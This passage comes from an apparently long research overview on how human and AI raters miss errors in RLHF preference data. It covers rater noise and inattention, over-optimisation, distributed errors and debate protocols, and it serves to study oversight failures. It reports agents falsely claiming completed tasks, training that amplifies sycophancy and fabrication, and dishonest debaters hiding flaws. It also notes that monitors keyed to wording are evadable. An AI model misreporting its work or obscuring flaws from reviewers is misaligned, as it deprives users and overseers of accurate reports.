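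Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias of this sort, assuming unlimited labels and a reward model of unlimited capacity. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They compare answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, and average the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If this average is positive, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' choices, the fitted reward favours agreement on average. The average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs, because a few pairs in which they overwhelmingly choose the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

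Hiring more raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many raters' labels in the same direction, in which case quality checks based on agreement will not remove the bias.

### Close answers and hidden differences

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) presents a theory of raters who look at answers only briefly, and who may be neither biased nor guessing at random. When raters split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be close in value, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. For example, the two file-path functions look about equally good to a rater who skims them, but very different to one who thinks of a folder called `/safedir_private`. A Bradley–Terry model treats both kinds of even split as a small difference in reward. Xing considers this dangerous because subtle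 faults are likely to produce the second kind.

The theory describes a rater's choice by

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = d + a\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after full consideration. The attention multiplier $a$ is zero or positive, and it is small when the difference is hard to notice. The default $d$ covers tendencies unrelated to quality, such as favoring the answer shown first or a familiar format. With $d = 0$ and $a = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When $d = 0$, a difference of 0.2 with $a = 1$ and a difference of 2 with $a = 0.1$ both produce a 55% preference.

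The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/(a\Delta)^2$, where $a$ is the rater's attention and $\Delta$ is the gap between the answers, so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels. For a gap of 2 and an error risk of at most 5%, Xing's lower bound is 2 labels with $a = 1$ and 82 with $a = 0.1$. Random flips also shrink the signal by a factor, and raise the number of labels needed by the inverse square of that factor.

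Xing also disputes the common rule of labeling the pairs on which raters split evenly. Under the ordinary model, those labels are the most informative. But if raters split evenly because nobody has noticed the difference between the answers, each new label is random.

### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

If attention were equal for all pairs, it would shrink every gap by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. In Xing's main example, where attention varies, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. At one of the scales Xing considers, the numbers are as follows.

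| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds for the better answer | Its wins in 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88 |

The better answer wins most of the comparisons in every pair. But when each pair is compared the same number of times, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their total wins. A wins 60 comparisons against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120, while B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. The fitted rewards are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, so a policy trained on them would favour B over A, the best answer. More labels would not correct the mistake, because the proportions would stay the same.

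The fit fails because a single score per answer forces the log-odds to add up. A's lead over B (0.4) plus B's lead over C (2.0) implies that A leads C by 2.4. Raters gave A a lead of only 0.4 over C because they hardly noticed what made it better. Xing proves that scores matching all the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. When they don't, the fit is a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developer collected and how often.

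The proof covers a fixed set of answers to one prompt. If a data set has only one pair of answers per prompt, no loop exists within any prompt. A neural reward model still links different prompts through features their answers share, but Xing leaves that case for later work. The example shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose raters choose answer X over answer Y 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. Three explanations fit these labels equally well. X may be better by 0.49, with raters giving the comparison their full attention. X may be better by 4.9, with raters giving it a tenth of their attention. Or Y may be better by 1, with raters giving it half their attention and favouring X by 0.99 by default.

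Xing proves in general that, for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice rates exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind therefore can't determine which rewards are correct. If the defaults are all zero, the majority choice identifies the better answer in each pair, but how much better it is remains unknown.

This result is fairly simple, because the theory has three unknowns for each pair and the data provide only one number. Extra assumptions, such as that raters pay equal attention to every pair, would remove much of the ambiguity if a developer could justify them.

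Extra measurements, such as response time, might also help. Xing analysed an existing data set in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but companies could cheaply record how long raters take.

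Xing assumes the formula for the rater's choice. It comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of obtaining it, but Xing acknowledges that the theory motivates the formula and doesn't imply it. The calculation of how many labels are needed depends on this formula, as does the diagnosis that low attention lies behind a near-even split. The condition on loops and the arithmetic that ranks B above A don't depend on it, because they hold for any choice rates of that pattern, whatever caused them.

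The formula also optimistically assumes that inattention alone never makes raters prefer the worse answer, because $a$ can't be negative. If a rater overlooks the hole in the `startswith` function and chooses it because the idiom is familiar, the theory can account for that choice only through the default $d$.

### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing calculated that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds could not be represented by giving each model a single score.

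Some inconsistency arises by chance, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The inconsistent share averaged 2.5% across these sets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. Xing therefore rejects the hypothesis that one score per model explains the votes ($p = 0.008$).

The misfit is small. The best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 of that would remain without sampling noise. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$), and it disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

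The test also doesn't show that inattention caused the loops. Xing notes that the votes combine many prompts and many people. If one model is good at code and another at poetry, even attentive voters could produce inconsistent loops. The scores also rank whole models, while a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Since nobody knows which labels in a real data set are wrong, researchers add errors deliberately and measure the effect. An early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found that training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in errors lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.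 The label-flip formula predicts this acceleration.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how much wrong labels harm direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labels. Policies trained with some labels flipped at random were compared with a model trained on the original labels, and a separate reward model judged their answers to 2,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% would have meant the flipped labels did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

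The usual check on a reward model can miss this kind of damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for the other. The label-flip formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for a slight preference and somewhat earlier for a strong one, so both results are roughly where expected.

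Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Swapping half the labels destroyed the preference signal, and the reward model's scores came to depend more on answer length rather than becoming random.

Wu also tried swapping 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the pairs with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what the reward model learns. The result is somewhat surprising, since the standard loss penalises a model most heavily for a label that contradicts a large gap. If it holds for larger models, it is bad news, because raters are probably most likely to mislabel close pairs.

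Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with systematic ones. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's data, flipping labels either at random or based on the length of the answers. The length-based flips created a bias towards short answers. The table shows how often the model ranked test pairs correctly after training with ordinary DPO and with Dr.DPO, a version designed to withstand noise.

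| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| 40%, according to length | 52.0% | 44.9% |

The systematic flips did more harm at the same rate and pushed the noise-resistant method below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The 2024 study's finding that its three types of noise did about equal damage therefore doesn't extend to errors tied to an obvious feature such as length.

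### Over-optimisation magnifies errors in the reward

Even a few errors in a reward model can badly distort a policy, because training searches for answers with high scores. A simple form of this search is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model gives 99 out of 100 answers scores that exactly match their true quality, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining answer is a confident fabrication with a true quality of −1, but the model scores it 3 because raters liked such answers.

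| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true quality | Share of fabrications returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.94 | 0.04 | 47% |

Moderate selection helps because it mostly picks the best of the honest answers. Strong selection picks a fabricated answer nearly half the time, and true quality falls sharply while the score keeps rising.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. The fabrications grow from 1% of answers to 11% with $\beta = 1$, 56% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99% with $\beta = 0.25$. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to make up for random label errors therefore also magnifies any systematic ones.

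Unbiased errors in the reward model matter too, because the top-scoring answer is often one that the model happened to overrate. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Then half of the gain in score from picking the top answer is real and half is error. True quality still rises with more selection, but more slowly than the score. It falls only if the reward model badly overrates some kind of answer that the policy can produce.

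Shapira and colleagues state this condition exactly. Training makes a behaviour more common when the behaviour has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. Because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores, a few highly scored bad answers can make bad behaviour more common even if bad answers score poorly on average. Training can't increase a behaviour in this way if the starting model never shows it.

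They checked the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. As predicted, best-of-$N$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

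Wu ran a similar test with the damaged reward models. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored that answer. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with half of them swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet the scores that every damaged model gave its selected answers rose as the number of candidates grew. The unswapped labels also came from fallible humans, so the test measures distance from the model trained on them rather than from the truth.

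### Do noise-robust losses, filtering or more data solve the problem?

With enough extra labels, a developer can tell which answer raters prefer despite random errors, but the extra labels don't restore the gap in reward that those errors shrank. Extra labels don't correct systematic errors, though they can help with hidden differences between answers if raters pay at least some attention to them. Even then, collecting enough labels may be too expensive, and uneven attention can still distort the ranking.

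Noise-robust losses are designed to correct for label errors during training. The simplest approach inverts the label-flip formula, $p = (p_{\text{obs}} - e)/(1-2e)$, which turns the observed 0.62 back into 0.7. This requires an estimate of $e$, and it removes the shrinkage but not the additional uncertainty.

The same correction makes the result worse when errors are systematic. In the 300-pair example, the confident wrong answer won 67% of comparisons. Correcting for a 20% random error rate raises this to 78%, because the formula treats the minority of correct labels as noise. Dr.DPO works differently, but it collapsed when label flips depended on length, which shows that a method designed for random noise can do worse than no protection when the errors have a pattern.

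Newer methods don't assume that all labels are equally unreliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* weights each label by how strongly the partly trained policy favours one answer over the other. When labels were flipped at random, the resulting policy beat one trained on the original labels at every flip rate tested. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the chance of a flip from the content of each pair. But if the chance of error can depend on content in any way, labels alone can't show whether raters like confident answers or choose them by mistake, so the method needs a further assumption about which errors are likely.

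The method of Cho and colleagues reduces the influence of pairs whose preference weakens sharply after a small adverse change to the model's parameters. It was more robust than Dr.DPO to both random and length-dependent label flips, but noise still lowered its performance. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random for a larger model, its win rate on a standard benchmark was 27.8%, compared with 35.7% in the main experiment without flips.

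Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ignore labels that conflict with the labels of similar answers. On a safety data set to which they had added errors, this cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, the best result among 16 methods. The policies improved less, with one model's score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rising from 0.727 to 0.745. The researchers concede that their method may fail when errors resemble a genuine pattern of preference. Raters who consistently reward confidence produce such a pattern, because similar answers all receive the same wrong label.

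Filtering removes suspect labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four data sets and scored the resulting policies with a separate reward model. The most reliable method deleted each pair whose label conflicted with the majority vote of six public reward models. It gave the highest average score on all four data sets. Many other methods did harm, and on one data set 8 of the 13 led to a lower score than no cleaning.

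Deleting suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, so neither answer was worth learning from. Part of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from removing poor prompts rather than rater mistakes.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't count how many mistakes each method caught or how many good labels it threw away. Automatic estimates of the error rate can't replace verified labels. Pan and colleagues ran a standard error-detection program on public data sets, and it flagged 4% of the labels in one human-labelled set, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a third. A rate so close to half suggests that the program was also flagging choices that are simply hard to predict.

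Filtering can remove systematic errors if the filter doesn't share them. But a committee of reward models trained on human preferences may well have learned the raters' bias toward confident or long answers. Filtering with that committee would then keep the wrong labels and remove the right ones, and scoring the trained model with a similar reward model would still show an improvement.

A developer who already knows the bias can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty needs a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a user's false belief, even if only by implication. They warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, which a policy trained against it may learn to exploit.

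## Why are errors spread across an answer harder to catch than errors in one place?

A rater can check every line of an answer, find nothing wrong, and still approve a bad answer if it contains distributed errors, which no single quotation shows. The parts of the answer may each be sound but conflict with one another, many slips may each be too small to matter but add up, or the answer may leave out something it needed.

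### A drone that climbs to the wrong height

Suppose a model writes a program that plans drone flights. These are the lines that matter, from three different files:

```python
# terrain.py
def safe_height(site):
    """Height in metres that clears every obstacle."""
    return tallest_obstacle(site) + 10

# autopilot.py
def climb_to(height):
    """Send the drone to a height in feet."""
    send("CLIMB", height)

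# mission.py
climb_to(safe_height(site))
```

At a site with a 50-metre mast, `safe_height` returns 60, in metres. `climb_to` then sends the drone to 60 feet, about 18 metres, and the drone hits the mast.

Each function works as described and would pass its own test. The line in `mission.py` reads naturally and mentions no units. To show the error, a reviewer has to compare the two descriptions and notice that the third file connects the two functions. It also isn't clear which line is wrong, since converting the units in any of the three files would fix the program. Running the whole program in a simulator would expose the problem at once, but a rater who only reads the code doesn't see that result.

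Small errors can combine into a large one. If a cost estimate multiplies ten quantities and the model rounds each one up by 4%, the result is 48% too high, but few raters would reject an answer over a single 4% rounding.

Omissions are hard to catch because the rater has no text to examine. The drone program might never check that the battery has enough charge for the return flight, and a rater will notice only if they think of the battery themselves. McAleese and colleagues say contractors may likewise struggle to spot an important problem that a critique doesn't mention. Some omissions can still be tied to a specific place in the answer. If a proof divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, a rater can point to the division.

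### How the work grows with length

The number of possible conflicts between parts of an answer grows much faster than the answer's length. An answer with 20 parts has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which would take more than three hours to compare at one minute per pair. An answer with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs. In practice, nobody compares every pair. Good reviewers keep track of recurring details, such as units, names and dates, and check each new passage against them, but this works well only for the conflicts they anticipate.

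Lapses of attention are also more likely to hide an error when catching it depends on two parts of an answer. A rater who has an 80% chance of taking in each part will take in an error in one place 80% of the time. If attention to each part is independent, the same rater will take in both of two conflicting parts 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and all three parts of a three-part conflict 51% of the time. The chance of catching the conflict is at most this high, because the rater must also notice that the parts disagree.

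If each half of an answer is read carefully by 80% of raters, and missing one half is independent of missing the other, 64% of raters take in both. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the same fifth of raters read neither half, the share who take in both is 80%. If raters tire, so that those who miss one half never miss the other, it is 60%. For conflicts between the beginning and end of a long answer, the share may be closer to 60%.

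Raters are also more likely to miss a slip in a long chain of reasoning, even when every slip is easy to see once found. If each step has a 1% chance of containing a slip, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A rater who catches 80% of slips would still leave at least one in the chain 18% of the time. A better model can have the same problem if its answers are longer. If it errs on one step in a thousand, a thousand-step answer also has a 63% chance of containing a slip.

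### Comments attached to quotations

A critique can help by directing the rater's attention, but its format affects which faults it is likely to describe. CriticGPT's critiques quote a passage of the answer and comment on it. While searching for a good critique, the program that runs CriticGPT deletes a final paragraph that contains no quotation, then makes the model begin a new one.

This format suits errors in one place because the rater can judge the comment by looking at the quoted line. A critic could also use it to flag errors spread across an answer, for example by quoting the call in `mission.py` and explaining that the units clash. But the rater would then have to open two other files to verify the comment.

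McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code, gave it no way to move between files, and say they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. They also kept only the largest block of code from each answer, so a conflict between two blocks, like the one in the drone program, could not appear in their evaluation.

### One label for the whole answer

Even if the rater notices the clash of units and prefers another program that converts metres to feet, the label records only that preference. Training on this comparison lowers the reward for the entire rejected program, including its correct obstacle calculation. Over many comparisons, a reward model may learn that unit conversions matter, but only if raters notice missing conversions often enough.

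More detailed feedback narrows down where an error is. In step-level feedback, a rater marks each step of a solution as right or wrong, or marks only the first wrong step. For a ten-step solution, marking the first wrong step distinguishes eleven cases (any of the ten steps, or none), compared with two for a verdict on the whole solution. A process reward model learns from such labels to score individual steps. Span-level feedback works similarly for prose, with the rater marking the sentence or passage that contains the error.

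Both methods work best when the error is in one place. If step 3 of a solution contradicts step 9, a rater reading in order will probably mark step 9, even if the mistake was in step 3. If an answer rounds ten figures by 4% each, a rater may accept every one. Raters can't mark an omission unless the instructions provide a separate box for missing material. Detailed marking also takes more time, which raters already lack.

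### Finding the first wrong step

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. For each one, the model being tested must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct.

In one example, the problem is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$ to get $\cos(-28°)$. The next step correctly replaces $\cos(-28°)$ with $\cos 28°$, and the solution ends with 28 instead of 152. That step is valid algebra applied to a wrong value, so raters could reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. Zheng and colleagues avoid such disputes by asking only about the earliest error.

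Even this simpler task was hard for people, although the annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and brought in up to two more if those three disagreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total, and the table shows results for the rest. The scores for the two OpenAI models combine accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, so a model cannot do well by always or never reporting an error.

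| Problem set | Solutions with a right final answer but a wrong step | Faulty solutions on which the first three annotators agreed | GPT-4o score | o1-mini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step. A rater who checks only the final answer would approve all of these solutions. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, but the annotators' difficulties don't depend on which models were tested.

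The benchmark also gives some evidence that step-level labels are better written by people than generated automatically. Five publicly available process reward models averaged between 26.6 and 42.1, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on step labels written by people averaged 56.5. They attribute the lower scores to a common automatic labelling method, which judges a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. If wrong steps often lead to right answers, these labels will often be wrong too. The models also differed in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

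*PROCESSBENCH* tests the ability to find single-point errors in long answers. Its definition of an error includes missing conditions and justifications, but the annotators had to assign every fault to one step. Solutions whose faults had no clear location may well be over-represented among the discarded 30%. Zheng and colleagues say only that the discarded solutions may involve especially difficult problems.

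### Right verdict, wrong reason

A rater can reject a faulty answer without finding its fault. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking both whether each solution is correct and what is wrong with it. Their data sets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts marked or described the errors, and a language model graded whether a tested model had found the same error as the expert.

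On adversarially chosen medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 out of 1 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones and correctly described the error in 80% of the flawed ones. A single clinician scored 0.55 and correctly described the error in 34%. The answer key came from experts who had pooled their views, so Recchia and colleagues suggest that several clinicians together might have done better than one.

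The hardest test used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a computer program worked but gave a faulty explanation. For instance, an argument might correctly say that a program fails but blame its handling of negative numbers, when it actually fails on an empty list. The best model's description of what was wrong with the argument matched the expert's 40.1% of the time, compared with a human expert baseline of 26.4%. When the test also included arguments with the wrong verdict, the figures were 76.8% and 59.6%.

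Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both models and annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments for the right conclusion. But the low scores may partly reflect the grading, which required each description to match one expert's explanation even though an argument can have several real flaws. Two competent reviewers who each found a different flaw would count as disagreeing. The researchers acknowledge that the task may be inherently ambiguous.

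This matters for training because a preference label doesn't include the rater's reason. A rater who rejects the drone program because it lacks comments produces the same correct label as one who noticed the mistake in the units. If the faulty program in the next pair has better comments, the rater who judges by comments will prefer it, and that label will be wrong.

Three of the *FindTheFlaws* data sets apply span-level feedback to prose by having experts judge every sentence of a solution. The evaluation excluded sentences that had no majority verdict of correct or flawed. This left 396 of 522 sentences about law, so experts apparently failed to agree on about a quarter of them. For solutions about surgery, the best model scored 0.936 at classifying sentences, and a majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.940. Classifying sentences one at a time makes contradictions hard to record, though,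 because two sentences can conflict without either being clearly false.

### The missing measurements

The arithmetic above gives good reasons to expect errors spread across an answer to be harder to catch, but it is not a measurement. McAleese, Zheng, Recchia and their colleagues don't report how often human raters miss contradictions between distant passages of a long document, bugs that span several files, or omissions. Their experiments mostly start from errors that somebody could describe or mark in advance, which favours errors that are easy to locate.

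Two studies of ordinary rating give more direct evidence. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, evaluators rarely objected to faults like those in the cherry-blossom answer, whose ending undercut its recommendations. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed most cases in which an answer misrepresented the user's request, although the two conflicting texts were on the same screen.

However, Hosking and colleagues' figures do not show that conflicts are harder to catch than other errors. The crowdworkers marked about one misrepresentation for every three that the researchers found, but only about one factual error for every five, probably because checking a fact meant leaving the page to look it up. The distance between pieces of evidence may matter more than how many there are.

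A direct test would start with long answers known to be correct. Researchers would plant an error in a single line of one copy and an equally serious conflict between distant lines in another, then give similar raters the same amount of time to find each. The difference in detection rates would measure the effect of spreading an error across an answer. To test omissions, the researchers would delete a necessary passage from a third copy.

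### Agents that claim to have finished

Conflicts between distant parts are especially likely in the records of AI agents, which may contain dozens of actions followed by a short closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task although the state of the system shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. The message looks fine by itself, and every action in the log may be legitimate, but the refund is missing from the log.

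Advani studied 9,876 runs by agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents were built on eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the benchmark automatically checks the final state of the database. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to include arguments for why an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

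False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Having a second party check the result may discourage false claims. But telecom was the only group of tasks with such a check, it had only 15 false successes, and it differed from the other groups in other ways.

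A second benchmark, AppWorld, covers personal tasks such as payments and shopping. Its agents record success or failure in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. In failed runs where the agent recorded a status, it reported success 75.8% of the time. This figure covers only two agent designs and older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. In typical false successes, the agent made many requests to read information and few or none to change anything.

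On tau2-bench, Advani identified false success by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully", so these labels don't prove that agents knew their claims were false. For example, a run could be labeled a false success if the agent changed the right booking but charged the wrong card. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

Language models that judged the records did little better than chance. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of instruction and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.640, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it. Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which suggests that its confident wording was misleading them. They also treated agents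 that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that falsely claimed success.

A much simpler program, which looked for characteristic words and phrases in the records, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the program ranked most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge model. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The program lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks, and agents could learn to avoid the wording it looks for. Comparing each claim directly with the database would be far more reliable.

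Advani did not test human raters. The same closing messages could fool people, since the crowdworkers trusted assertive wording, but people might also be more willing to search the log for the refund. A rater who sees only the conversation, and not the log or the database, cannot discover that the claim is false.

Agents can also reach the right result in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited by Advani, found breaches of procedure in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. An agent might skip a check that company policy requires and still leave the database in the correct state, so looking only at the outcome would miss the error, as with the mathematical solutions.

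### When nobody can find the flaw

In the cases so far, someone with enough time could find the fault and explain it to the rater. But with some arguments, an expert knows the conclusion is false and still can't say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had been using human debaters and physics questions to test debate, in which two opponents argue before a less knowledgeable judge.

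They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater could say only that there was a mistake somewhere and that each step was probably fine. Checking individual steps didn't help the judge, because nearly all of them were correct.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$, and therefore no prime factors at all. The honest debater can prove the conclusion false with a standard test. But saying which half is wrong would reveal where a factor lies, and nobody has the computing power to find the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and every range the judge examines will almost certainly contain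 no factor.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could find no obvious feature that set dishonest arguments apart. They also describe a general method in which the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the desired conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. This gives the debater a stock of plausible false claims from which to argue for the conclusion.

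Honest arguments can look just like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and one had around 30 points when it was less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent points, the chance that all of them hold is only 74%. A dishonest opponent could therefore make the same objection to a sound argument, that it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

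Barnes and Christiano give examples but don't measure how often the tactic succeeds. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Writing everything out for the judge doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, reasoning that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to produce in a form a person can check.

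### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different set of rules. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim, bets that its probability is too high or too low, and defends it by splitting it further. After several rounds, the claims are simple enough for a human judge to decide.

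Suppose an argument consists of 20 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the older rules, an honest opponent attacking one claim would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the false one. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. In a simplified version of the scoring, the prover wins or loses the difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 95% is too low, it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, which averages to zero. Betting that 95% is too high also averages to zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows something about the claims that the estimator has missed.

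The estimator can do this while rejecting the conclusion, because it gives probabilities for combinations of claims as well as for single ones. It can give each of 20 claims a 95% probability and give zero probability to all 20 being true together.

The same tactic could defeat an honest prover. Suppose all 20 claims are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator could again say that exactly one is false. This implies that the true conclusion is certainly false, but no single probability is off by more than 5 percentage points, so the prover gains little by exposing the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is.

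An argument that needs all 20 of its claims has $\rho = 20$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this fragile argument with the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho = 4$. An estimator would have to misjudge at least one study by 25 percentage points to deny this conclusion outright, which is a large enough error for the prover to exploit.

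The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable and it can answer every question the argument raises. Second, an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover, even one whose argument is unstable and obfuscated, without using vastly more computation than the prover. The protocol rejects a sound argument if it is too unstable. This is safer than accepting a false one, but the method may be unable to confirm a correct program in which every part is essential. The suggested remedy is to support the program with enough tests that no single one is decisive.

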